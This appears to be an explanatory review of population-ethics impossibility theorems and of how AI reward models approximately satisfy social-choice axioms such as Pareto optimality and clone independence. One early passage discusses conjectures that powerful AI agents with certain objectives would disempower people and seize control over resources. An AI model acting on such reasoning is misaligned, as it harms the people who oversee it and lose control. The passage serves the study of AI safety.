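Eckersley proposes uncertain objectives for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as systems that allocate medical care, assess the risk posed by criminal defendants, or control weapons. In Eckersley's view, using an objective that ranks every outcome in such cases is a kind of "type error", and it would be irresponsible to build one answer into the system because people don't agree on which condition to give up.

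Some methods for learning an objective from people let them report that they can't choose between two options, but treat this as a lack of information or as a sign that the options are about equally good. Eckersley thinks people sometimes can't choose because they are torn between values that can't be traded off, and that the objective should represent this.

When two outcomes are unranked, the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or research the question. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. If the system has probabilities for which action is best, it could choose at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best. Or it could take the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

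One objection is that the system must still act. If two patients need the last hospital bed and the system can't rank their claims, doing nothing leaves the bed empty, which is probably worse than giving it to either patient. Averaging each outcome's value across the rival moral theories would restore a complete ranking, but the impossibility theorems apply to that ranking too. Eckersley accepts that any decision rule will sometimes violate the conditions, at least through inaction, but argues that choosing at random among well-supported actions avoids systematically favouring one value over another.

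The rule about asking for supervision works better for short cycles than for long ones. When totalism, averagism and geometrism are equally likely, each step of the cycle wins by 67% to 33%, and a cautious system would ask for help. In the even mixture over a 100-step cycle, each step wins by 99% to 1%. If a system that asks only when the margin is below 90 percentage points faced these 100 choices one after another, it would make every swap without asking and end up where it started.

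Eckersley also suggests that uncertain objectives might make powerful AI systems less dangerous. Many researchers worry that almost any specific goal gives a system a reason to disempower people who might interfere with it. An agent that isn't sure what is best may be more willing to tolerate others, and Eckersley compares totalitarian movements, which have often claimed moral certainty. This leads to two conjectures, neither of which Eckersley proves:

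- *Totalitarian convergence.* Powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower other agents in almost all cases.
- *Pluralistic non-convergence.* Powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do so, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

The bounds on cycles don't support either conjecture, because they concern how an objective ranks outcomes, not what an agent does to bring them about. Uncertainty also may not be enough. Control over resources helps increase total welfare, average welfare and the welfare of the best off, and if all the rankings in a mixture favour seizing that control, the system is not uncertain about whether to do it.

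## Do small violations stay small when populations are large?

While a mixture of rankings spreads its violations over several theories, a single theory can break one condition when populations are small and another when they are large. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed such theories in 1983, under the name *variable-value* theories, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng studied one of them in 1989. In these theories, an extra person adds less value the more people there are, so small populations are ranked much as in totalism and large ones much as in averagism.

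### From total to average

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, use this formula for a population of n people:

value = average welfare × (1 − e^(−n/α)).

When n is much smaller than α, the second factor is close to n/α, so value is proportional to total welfare. When n is much larger than α, the factor is close to 1 and value is simply the average. Suppose α is 1 billion. We can apply the formula to the three populations of the Mere Addition Paradox, first at their original sizes and then with every group enlarged by the same factor:

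| People in A | Value of A | Value of A+ | Value of Z | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.100 | 0.189 | 0.190 | Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion |
| 16.1 million | 1.597 | 1.592 | 1.600 | Both this and Mere Addition |
| 1 billion | 63.2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | Mere Addition |

The middle row covers only the range from about 16.02 to 16.15 million people. In that range, the compromise does worse than either theory it combines, because it produces a ranking that Bykvist's principles rule out.

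The theory nearly satisfies Mere Addition when populations are small. If a million people have an average welfare of 100, an extra person makes things worse only if their welfare is below about 0.05. With a billion people the cutoff is about 42, and with ten billion it is 99.95. Adding one person still causes only a tiny violation. For example, adding one person with welfare 1 to a billion people at 100 lowers the value from 63.2 by about 0.00000003. But adding 99 billion such people lowers it to 1.99, a loss of 97%.

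Large populations also bring a new problem. Arrhenius and colleagues point out that Ng's theory, like averagism, implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. Starting from ten billion people at 100, adding ten billion at 1 lowers the value to 50.5, while adding a billion people in torment at −100 lowers it only to 81.8.

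In return, the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. No population at welfare 2 can have a value above 2, however large it is, so none can be better than a population of more than about 20 million people at welfare 100. But this protection depends on α, and setting α to 1 billion is not realistic. About 120 billion people have already lived, so with that α the theory would be almost indistinguishable from averagism in practice.

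To find how large α would have to be, Spears and Stefánsson imagine a history with 120 billion past people at welfare 1, a billion people at 2 who have excellent lives by today's standards, and a trillion future people at 10. They assume that adding one more excellent present-day life, such as a happy professor's, would not make this history worse, which requires α to be at least 2.35 trillion. With that value, 10 billion very good lives rank below 1.3 trillion lives that each have 1% of the welfare. The number of lives needed for this ranking is 1 trillion under totalism and 1.13 trillion under a second variable-value theory, which gives the most weight to the worst off.

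Both theories still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, because they protect large enough populations of excellent lives. But anyone who finds what totalism implies at 1 trillion repugnant will hardly be reassured by 1.3 trillion. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that one could avoid this result by capping how much any one person's welfare can contribute, but then huge gains to people who are already very well off could add no value. One could also claim that the professor's life does harm in a history where most people are five times better off, though few people would say this about their own lives.

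### A small credence with a large effect

Someone who can't decide between totalism and averagism might divide their credence between them. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) study what happens if we choose by expected moral value, the sum of the values the theories give an option, each weighted by our credence in that theory. They prefer this to following the theory we find most probable. If we have only 10% credence in that theory, following it could mean choosing an option that we are 90% sure is much worse.

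Suppose n people have welfare 100, and we can add one person with welfare 1. This raises the total by 1 and lowers the average by 99/(n + 1). If we have 1% credence in totalism and 99% in averagism, and count one unit of average welfare the same as one unit of total welfare, the addition has positive expected value once n exceeds about 9,800. If a unit of average welfare counts a million times as much, the threshold rises to about 9.8 billion. Dividing our credence therefore brings us closer to averagism when populations are small and to totalism when they are large, which is the opposite of how a variable-value theory behaves.

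The effect can be much bigger when a choice determines how many people will ever live. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion people per century, and that the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its welfare. Future people would outnumber the present generation 10,000 to one, so on totalism the reduction is worth about 10% of a generation's welfare. The net gain on totalism is 99 times the loss on a theory that counts only existing people. The sacrifice is therefore justified even if credence in totalism is only about 1% of credence in the other theory. In a similar calculation about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of gain to loss is 100 million to one.

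An even mixture of totalism, averagism and geometrism breaks each strict condition with a probability of only 1/3, but it loses this advantage if we choose by expected value and the populations are large enough. We then always follow totalism's ranking and choose Z over A.

These results depend on comparing amounts of value between theories. Some philosophers, including Broome, consider such comparisons impossible, and Bykvist's measure avoids them. A theory determines only the ratios between differences in value, so we can multiply all its values by a million without changing what it implies. The figures for extinction and settlement assume that both theories give the same value to a benefit for an existing person. Another approach rescales the theories so that their values have the same range or variance, which gives them more equal influence. Greaves and Ord find that totalism can still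 dominate under some versions of this approach, but they leave open whether it would do so in realistic cases.

The exchange rate between the theories must also stay fixed as the population grows, and an averagist could object to that. If both theories must value a benefit to an existing person equally in every population, then one unit of average welfare counts as n units of total welfare in a population of n people. In the example with one extra person, the loss according to averagism is then always about 99, so a 1% credence in totalism is never enough for totalism to prevail.

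A *critical-level* theory can also outweigh totalism. Such a theory adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds some fixed level, which is zero for totalism. Greaves and Ord show that credences in several of these theories have the same effect as a credence in a single one. For example, a 40% credence in totalism and a 10% credence in a critical level of 100 have the same effect as a 50% credence in a critical level of 20. A vast population at welfare 10 then counts as a vast loss, so a fairly small credence in a high critical level can reverse totalism's ranking.

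Whatever the combined level is, a large enough population of lives just above it still has higher expected moral value than any population of excellent lives. Greaves and Ord partly defend this result. Most rivals to totalism imply that A is better than Z by a modest amount, while totalism implies that Z is better by an amount that grows without limit as Z's population grows. Choosing Z could therefore be a sensible hedge even if A is better. They also have some sympathy with readers who would rather give up expected moral value than let a theory they think almost certainly false determine their largest decisions.

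### People whom the choice doesn't affect

Someone who is certain that averagism is true can still reach the same verdicts as a totalist. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) examines the effect of a *background population*, people whose welfare is the same whatever we choose.

Suppose we must add either A, a million people at welfare 100, or Z, a hundred million at welfare 2, to a background of N people at welfare zero. The overall average is 100 million/(N + 1 million) with A and 200 million/(N + 100 million) with Z. The average with Z is higher when N exceeds 98 million, so averagism then ranks adding Z above adding A.

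Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, averagism's rankings approach those of a critical-level theory. The critical level is the background's average welfare, because adding a group raises the overall average roughly in proportion to the group's size and to how far its average exceeds the background's. Variable-value theories approach the same limit. Many egalitarian theories instead approach theories that add up people's welfare after giving extra weight to the worse off.

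If the background's average is 10 instead of zero, A counts for +90 million and Z for −800 million, so averagism ranks adding A first. But a million people in torment at −100 count for only −110 million, so averagism also ranks adding them above adding Z. The background determines which of these results we get. A critical-level theory gives only one of them, so averagism is worse in this respect.

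The second theory that Spears and Stefánsson calibrated avoids the repugnant result. But in some cases, adding a single person whose welfare is just below that of the best-off members of the background population makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives can compensate. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy" to them.

Real backgrounds may be enormous. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years. To see the effect, they compare a present generation of 10¹⁰ people at welfare 1 with a possible future population of 10¹⁷ at welfare 2, and assume a background average of zero and a 50% risk of losing that future. Their results imply that the present generation should give up these shares of its welfare to reduce the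 risk by one in a billion:

| Theory | Background population | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Averagism | none | 0.0000002% |
| Averagism | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Averagism | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical level of zero | any | 2% |

An averagist could reply that a mouse should count for less than a person. If we weight animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, mammals alone still count as about 10¹³, the second row of the table. Or the averagist could ignore everyone present choices can't affect, including the dead. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people living at different times would then be averaging over different populations. Two averagists who know the same facts could together produce an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have produced.

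The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement in every real choice, because the size of the background population it requires depends on the options. If our descendants could number 10⁵², a background of 10²⁰ vertebrates would be small.

### Does every theory have a repugnant conclusion?

Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion leaves out background populations for no good reason. They count a theory as having a repugnant implication if, with some background population, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of excellent lives. On this wider definition, totalism, averagism and variable-value theories all have repugnant implications.

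The main theorem uses a condition called Aggregation. If we add enough people at one welfare level to any fixed group, the result must be worse than everyone being slightly above that level, and better than everyone being slightly below it. The proof starts with a huge background population whose lives are worth living, but less good than the barely good lives we might add. By Aggregation, adding the excellent lives leaves the whole population worse than if everyone were slightly above the background's level. Adding enough barely good lives instead makes it better than if everyone were slightly below the level of those lives. As long as a larger, perfectly equal population with higher positive welfare is better than a smaller one with lower welfare, adding the barely good lives is better than adding the excellent ones. The proof still works if any number of terrible lives must be added along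 with the barely good ones.

Averagism can even be repugnant where totalism isn't. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten people already have welfare −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. The first option gives an average of −0.5 and a total of −10, and the second gives an average of about −0.01 and a total of about −100. So averagism favours adding the 10,000 barely good lives, while totalism favours adding the ten good ones.

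Some theories, such as those that judge a population by its worst-off member, violate Aggregation. To include them, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again to cover tiny benefits to people who exist anyway. They conclude that every plausible theory has some repugnant implication, so having one can't be a reason to reject a theory. But their framework gives each life a single number and requires a complete ranking of populations, so it excludes Lexical Totalism and theories that leave some populations unranked.

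Arrhenius instead suggests that a requirement that rules out nearly every theory may be too strong, and that the original, narrower requirement could still be reasonable. This has some merit, because in Parfit's case we give up a world in which everybody flourishes, whereas an averagist chooses Z only if the world will contain a great many people with poor lives anyway. But every real choice has a background population, if only of people who have died, so averagism does better only in far-fetched cases. Bykvist's Inclusion principle also can't show that averagism is closer to avoiding repugnance, because averagism and totalism each have repugnant implications that the other lacks.

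### Does the choice of theory matter for climate policy?

Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that policymakers may not have to settle these disputes, because rival theories may recommend the same policy. Their most realistic example is a programme that improves the education and social status of young women in developing countries. They suppose that the programme makes people's lives better, leads women to have fewer children, and slows climate change enough to add more good lives later than it prevents this century. Total and average welfare would then both rise, so totalism and averagism would both favour the programme.

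The example shows that agreement is possible, but not how common it is. Arrhenius and colleagues stipulate the programme's effects, and admit that social science couldn't establish them with such certainty. If the programme prevented more good lives than it made possible, totalism might oppose it while averagism supported it. Theories can also agree on the best policy but disagree about the alternatives. A politician who has to compromise may need to know how much worse it is to cut emissions by 95% than by 100%. Animals are a further difficulty, since environmental changes may affect their numbers much more than their average welfare.

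Preventing extinction is a harder test. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that ordinary economic growth and human development might reduce the risk of extinction so much that totalism would recommend little extra spending to prevent it. If a generation could buy safety at the price Greaves and Ord imagine, totalism would strongly favour paying, but a theory that counts only existing people would not.

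Arrhenius and colleagues also propose applying the conditions only to populations that could ever matter for policy, with a generous limit such as 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. Totalism could be correct up to that limit, with extra people adding less and less value beyond it. This is a variable-value theory that departs from totalism only for populations larger than any that will ever exist. It satisfies the restricted conditions of one of Arrhenius's theorems and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

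They also consider the objection that value should vary smoothly with population size. They think this smoothness would force totalism to hold at every size, but that doesn't follow from the condition they state, which requires only that value be an infinitely differentiable function of population size. Such a function can be a straight line up to some point and then level off. Their conclusion would need the stronger condition that the function's behaviour over any interval determines it everywhere.

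A more serious problem is that the limit does little to reduce the repugnance. Suppose no population can exceed 10⁵⁸, and an excellent life has 100 times the welfare of one barely worth living. Totalism then still implies that for any population of up to 10⁵⁶ excellent lives, including the ten billion in Parfit's example, some possible population of lives barely worth living is at least as good.

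## What happens when reward models are made to satisfy axioms approximately?

Philosophers choose a population axiology by argument, so they usually know which axiom it breaks. A reward model's ranking comes from optimisation over data, and it can break an axiom that the model's developers never meant to give up. Researchers have recently identified when this happens and looked for ways to make the violations rarer or smaller.

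### How fitting a reward model combines preferences

The training data usually consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the response an annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% probability. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the sum of log(1 + e^(−g)) over all comparisons, where g is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if g is 1, and 1.31 if g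 is −1.

If y wins 70% of its comparisons with z, the best reward gap between them is 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator is unsure and picks y 70% of the time, or 70% of annotators firmly prefer y and the rest z. In the second case, the loss function determines how the reward compromises between people who disagree.

When every response can have its own reward, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average predicted win rate against the others equals its actual one. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. Unrestricted fitting therefore satisfies unanimity and violates IIA, as the Borda count does. Many developers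 replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting. The rewards then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant when the voters are written principles, such as "prefer the more helpful response", because three or four principles will all agree far more often than hundreds of annotators do.

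### A single formula for every response

A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't store a separate reward for each one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest alternative, which they call linear social choice. Each response has d numerical features, which might come from a language model's internal representation. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and fitting chooses the weights. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum, with unobserved weights. They examine unanimity, which they call Pareto optimality, and a second axiom called *pairwise majority consistency*. If the majority's preferences between pairs form a ranking, and some choice of weights produces that ranking, the second axiom requires the reward to produce it too.

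They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss violates both axioms on some data sets, and so does minimising almost any other convex loss. Their counterexample makes near-copies of three responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying one is enough. Here is a version with three annotators, two of whom have weights (1, 1) while the third has weights (−1, 0):

| Response | Features | Score for annotators 1 and 2 | Score for annotator 3 | Fitted reward |
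|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.53 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−0.002, 0.003) | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0002 |

All three annotators prefer d to c, but the fitted weights, about (0.35, 0.18), rank c above d. The majority ranking is a, b, d, c. The weights (1, 1) would produce that ranking, so the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency.

The annotators disagree about every pair except c and d. Larger weights would fit the majority's choices better but the minority's worse, so the disputed pairs keep the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget that goes mostly to comparisons between responses with very different features, or to directions that are common in the data. Responses c and d have nearly identical features, so reversing their order adds almost nothing to the loss.

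The reversal is also very mild, since the fitted model gives c a 50.004% chance of beating d. The proof depends on placing the two responses close together, and like Arrow's theorem, it guarantees a violation without giving a minimum size. But as Halpern and colleagues note, later training can shift a lot of probability between responses with similar rewards, so a small error in the reward may not stay small.

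Ge and colleagues also prove that a linear rule must sometimes violate Pareto optimality if it uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair. Developers who keep only the majority's choice therefore can't solve the problem by changing the loss. A rule that uses more information can solve it, as Ge and colleagues' Leximax Copeland does. Leximax Copeland fills the ranking from the top. At each position it tries the remaining responses in order of majority wins, and accepts the first that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it doesn't work by minimising a loss.

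### Richer models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that reward models can still violate both axioms, even with only three voters, when a polynomial of any fixed degree replaces the linear formula. For degree k, their counterexample uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. They place the responses so that exactly one polynomial fits best, and for two nearly identical responses, that polynomial gives the higher reward to the one every voter ranks lower.

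Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer, if the size of the network's parameters is suitably limited. The construction needs 27 responses when the layer has two units and about 1.5 million when it has 100. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of any fixed size can fail too.

These proofs fix the type of model first, then construct a data set on which it fails. A developer with a fixed data set could instead choose a model flexible enough to give each response in the data its own reward. By the Borda result, that model would respect every unanimous preference among those responses, but it might still reverse unanimous preferences between new ones.

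With linear rewards, a comparison between two responses depends only on the difference between their features. Its direction determines which voters prefer which response, and its length affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy assume that the differences in the data cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length, and that at least two voters have weights pointing in different directions. They show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, then satisfies Pareto optimality for every possible pair of responses, including pairs outside the data.

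To see why, suppose the fitted weights reversed a direction that every voter prefers. We could turn the weights towards that direction, keeping their length fixed, and bring them closer to every voter's weights. With uniform data, this would reduce each voter's part of the loss, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

The result still holds if the lengths vary within some limit, as long as their distribution is the same in every direction and for every voter. It can fail if the lengths depend on direction, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample, where the directions are uniform but the lengths trace an ellipse. Developers can fix this by rescaling every difference to length 1, which doesn't change any linear voter's preferences. Uneven directions are harder to correct, because developers may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. The theorem also assumes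 a continuous spread of directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite data set would need. With hundreds of features, the number could be very large.

Even ideal data don't guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that we should want it here. If 51% of votes follow one set of weights and 49% follow another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first set entirely, and to switch entirely to the second if two percentage points of the votes change sides. A reward between the two often seems more sensible.

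### Failures that better training can't fix

More features, a larger network or more data can't resolve majority cycles like Condorcet's, because every ranking reverses at least one majority in the cycle. When the majorities in a cycle of three responses are equally large, unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting gives all three responses the same reward. Pairwise majority consistency doesn't apply when majorities form a cycle, so a reward can satisfy it and still override some majorities.

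If each annotator's ranking is consistent, any one of those rankings respects every unanimous preference, so unanimous preferences can't form a cycle. If a linear reward can produce a ranking that respects them all, as in Ge and colleagues' model, then a violation of Pareto optimality comes from the loss or the data. Otherwise, developers need different features or a richer type of reward.

The second situation can arise with only three responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which responses a, b and c have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them c, b, a, and a negative weight ranks them a, b, c. No weight produces any of the other four rankings. If everyone ranks b first, c second and a last, no linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality.

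### Buying the axioms with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues respond by adding a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward. With a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for b, the rewards of a, b and c become 0, 2.001 and 2, which is the required order. Slack could produce any ranking without help from the features, so Nasipuri and colleagues look for the smallest total amount that satisfies the axioms. Their method has four steps:

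1. List every pair of responses on which a majority of annotators agree, including the unanimous pairs.
2. If the majority preferences contain cycles, remove enough pairs to break them.
3. For each remaining pair, require the preferred response's reward to be higher by at least a fixed margin η, and keep every weight between −1 and 1.
4. Among all weights and slacks that meet these requirements, find those with the smallest total slack, ignoring signs.

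This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Without the limit on the weights in step 3, multiplying all the weights by a large number would meet any margin that a linear reward can meet, and would make the slack look negligible.

To break cycles, Nasipuri and colleagues order the responses by how many majority contests they lose, starting with the fewest. They then drop every majority preference for a later response over an earlier one. This never removes a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and everything that b beats, so a loses fewer contests and comes earlier. A response that beats all the others loses none, so it keeps all its wins and gets the highest reward. An earlier version of the program dropped every non-unanimous majority preference whenever it found a cycle, and could fail to put such a response first. The new method may still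 remove up to five times as many pairs as necessary.

Unlike Leximax Copeland, the program has a solution for any data. Leximax Copeland returns nothing if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences.

The amount of slack needed to satisfy the axioms depends heavily on η. In the example with features 0, 1 and 2, the minimum total slack is 1.5η. A weight of η/2 and a slack of 1.5η for b achieve this minimum, giving rewards of 0 for a, 2η for b and η for c. If η is 0.001, the total slack is only 0.0015, but a linear reward still can't produce the ranking. A small total therefore doesn't mean that a linear reward nearly satisfies the axioms.

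The general bounds have the same limitation. With m responses, we can set the weights to zero and use slack to space the rewards η apart, which takes a total slack of at most ηm²/4. Nasipuri and colleagues describe data that require at least half that much. The annotators in those data all agree, but the features are so similar that the linear part can supply at most half of any required gap. If η is 1/m², the total slack never exceeds 1/4, however many responses there are, but this is because the required gaps shrink as responses are added.

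Needing some slack also doesn't prove that every linear reward fails, because a linear reward might rank all the pairs correctly but by less than η. Nasipuri and colleagues give a separate test for this. They also show that a linear reward can produce any ranking when there are at most d + 1 responses with d features and the features have no special alignment.

### From slack to a usable reward

A new response has no slack, so developers have to score it with the weights alone, and the guarantee doesn't cover the weights without the slack. Minimising slack also doesn't always find the weights with the fewest violations. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four responses have features −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. With η = 1, a negative weight gives the smallest total slack, about 3.03, but it reverses four of the six pairs,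 while a positive weight reverses only two.

Their second program therefore adds a penalty whenever the gap from the weights alone falls short of η for a pair. It minimises the total slack plus λ times the total shortfall, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on the weights. In the example, λ = 30 gives the better weight and raises the slack to 4.95. However large λ is, the total slack is at most (η + Δ√d)m²/4, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a listed pair.

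The shortfall is used in place of the number of violations because counting violations exactly requires a yes/no variable for each pair, which makes the problem too hard to solve at scale. In one experiment, the shortfall fell steadily as λ rose from 0 to 200, but the share of reversed pairs fell less regularly.

### What the experiments found

Nasipuri and colleagues compared both programs with a linear Bradley–Terry model by counting how many pairs the weights reversed without the slack. They first used artificial data with 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, and varied how much the voters disagreed. The second program reversed the fewest pairs at every level of disagreement, and Bradley–Terry did much worse, especially when the voters disagreed a lot. With only six responses and five features, neither program reversed any pairs, as expected from the result about d + 1 responses.

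The real data came from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Google DeepMind built to mediate group discussions. In each of 2,710 small elections, five participants ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections at a time, which gave 2,000 responses, and represented each response by 768 features. The table shows the average share of pairs that each method reversed:

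| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Slack plus shortfall | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |

The second program's violation rate is 16.12 percentage points lower than Bradley–Terry's, a 92% reduction. Most of the improvement is on split votes. The rate for unanimous pairs, which make up about a quarter of the total, falls by only 1.8 points.

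With η = 0.00001, the total slack was 0.0021 for the first program and 0.0025 for the second. If all weights were zero, a total slack of at most 0.02 would be enough to satisfy the axioms, because four statements need at most 4η. Relative to this bound, the linear part reduces the slack needed by about nine-tenths.

The results are much less impressive with fewer features. Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the 768 features and repeated the comparison:

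| Elections | Features | All pairs, second program | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, second program | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 27.95% | 31.30% | **13.69%** | 14.93% |
| 100 | 50 | 22.76% | 27.96% | **9.97%** | 11.13% |
| 100 | 75 | 18.64% | 25.18% | **7.81%** | 7.92% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.51% | 23.37% | 5.91% | **5.70%** |
| 500 | 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | **8.34%** |
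| 500 | 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | **6.70%** |
| 500 | 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | **6.29%** |
| 500 | 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | **3.34%** |

The second program always reverses fewer pairs overall than Bradley–Terry, but in five of the eight settings it reverses more unanimous pairs, and those reversals are the hardest to defend. The first program reverses more unanimous pairs than Bradley–Terry in all eight. A likely reason is that both programs treat a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote alike, while the Bradley–Terry loss counts every vote. The second program could penalize reversing unanimous pairs more heavily, but Nasipuri and colleagues don't test this.

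Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same comparisons they used to choose the weights. Each election has four statements and therefore three independent differences, so the full model had 768 weights to fit 1,500 independent differences across 500 elections. This flexibility may partly explain its low violation rate, which could be much higher for new statements. The experiments include no test on held-out responses, although the need to handle such responses motivated using the weights alone.

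The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Bradley–Terry. Its weights had to stay between −1 and 1, and the optimiser stopped after at most 100 iterations, so a better fit might have had fewer violations. Nasipuri and colleagues didn't include Leximax Copeland in the experiments. They also didn't train a language model on any of the rewards, so we don't know whether fewer reversed pairs would lead to responses that people prefer.

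### Near-duplicate responses

A reward model can also be sensitive to which responses are in the data. Language models often produce many near-identical versions of the same answer, which voting theorists call clones. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response a to b, 50% prefer a to c, and 65% prefer b to c. The average win rate is 55% for a and 52.5% for b, so unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting ranks a above b. If we add a close paraphrase of c, a's average falls to 53.3% and b's rises to 56.7%, so b now ranks above a, even though no annotator has changed their mind about a and b. The reward violates IIA in the same way the Borda count does.

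Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a requirement that is itself approximate. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly the same reward, and adding the new response must barely change the rewards of all the earlier ones. The standard method fails this requirement. Procaccia and colleagues satisfy it by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In the example, c and its paraphrase would split c's original weight, and a would stay ahead.

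They tested this on AI-written answers to one prompt, with AI models as annotators, using one data set with added clones and one without. The clones changed the standard reward much more than the weighted one. The proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as a response's features change. But "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" might have similar features, and the method would then treat a safe answer and a dangerous one as near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that developers no longer have to find the duplicates but must decide which responses count as close.

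In ordinary elections, the corresponding axiom is much more fragile. Two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and some voting rules guarantee that removing one of them doesn't affect the result, except that the other may inherit the win. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, asks what happens if a few voters separate the two. Consider 101 voters:

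- 50 voters: a, then b, then c
- 50 voters: c, then b, then a
- 1 voter: a, then c, then b

Here b and c are perfect clones, and only one voter separates a from b. If a wins, removing a should make its near-clone b win, but c beats b by 51 votes to 50. If b wins, removing b should make its clone c win, but a beats c by 51 to 50. If c wins, removing c should make b win, but a beats b by 51 to 50. So every rule that follows the majority between two candidates fails. With more voters, the near-clones can be as close to perfect clones as we like.

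Delemazure also tries a weaker axiom, which requires only that we can safely remove at least one of the two near-clones. With four or more candidates, three well-known rules that handle perfect clones correctly still violate it, however close the near-clones are.

These failures are less common in real data. In 2,581 of the Habermas Machine elections, Delemazure examined pairs of statements that only one of the five participants had separated. Under ranked pairs, a rule that handles perfect clones correctly, 83% of these pairs satisfied the original, stronger axiom, compared with 71% under the Borda count, the rule that unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting follows. In Scottish council elections, where parties often run several candidates, the figures for similarly close pairs were 94% and 84%. Rules that handle perfect clones correctly therefore seem to provide some protection against near-clones,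 though no theorem guarantees it.

Procaccia and colleagues avoid Delemazure's impossibility partly because they require the rewards to stay nearly the same, while Delemazure requires the winner to stay the same. When two responses are almost tied, a tiny change in their rewards can change which one comes first.

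## Does approximate satisfaction help once a system acts on its objective?

A tiny change in rewards can matter because a system acts on some of the options it ranks and discards the rest. An assistant gives the answers that its training favoured, and a planning system carries out the plan with the highest score. Whether a low violation rate protects anyone therefore depends on which cases arise and what the system does in them.

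### When cases arrive as they did in testing

If an objective violates an axiom in 0.1% of test cases and a system then makes a million decisions in similar cases, we should expect about 1,000 violations. Cutting the rate to 0.01% would prevent about 900 of them, and halving the harm from each violation would halve the total harm, even though some violations would remain in both cases.

The mix of cases in testing doesn't have to match the mix in use exactly. If no case is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the violation rate in use is at most ten times the tested rate of 0.1%, or 1%.

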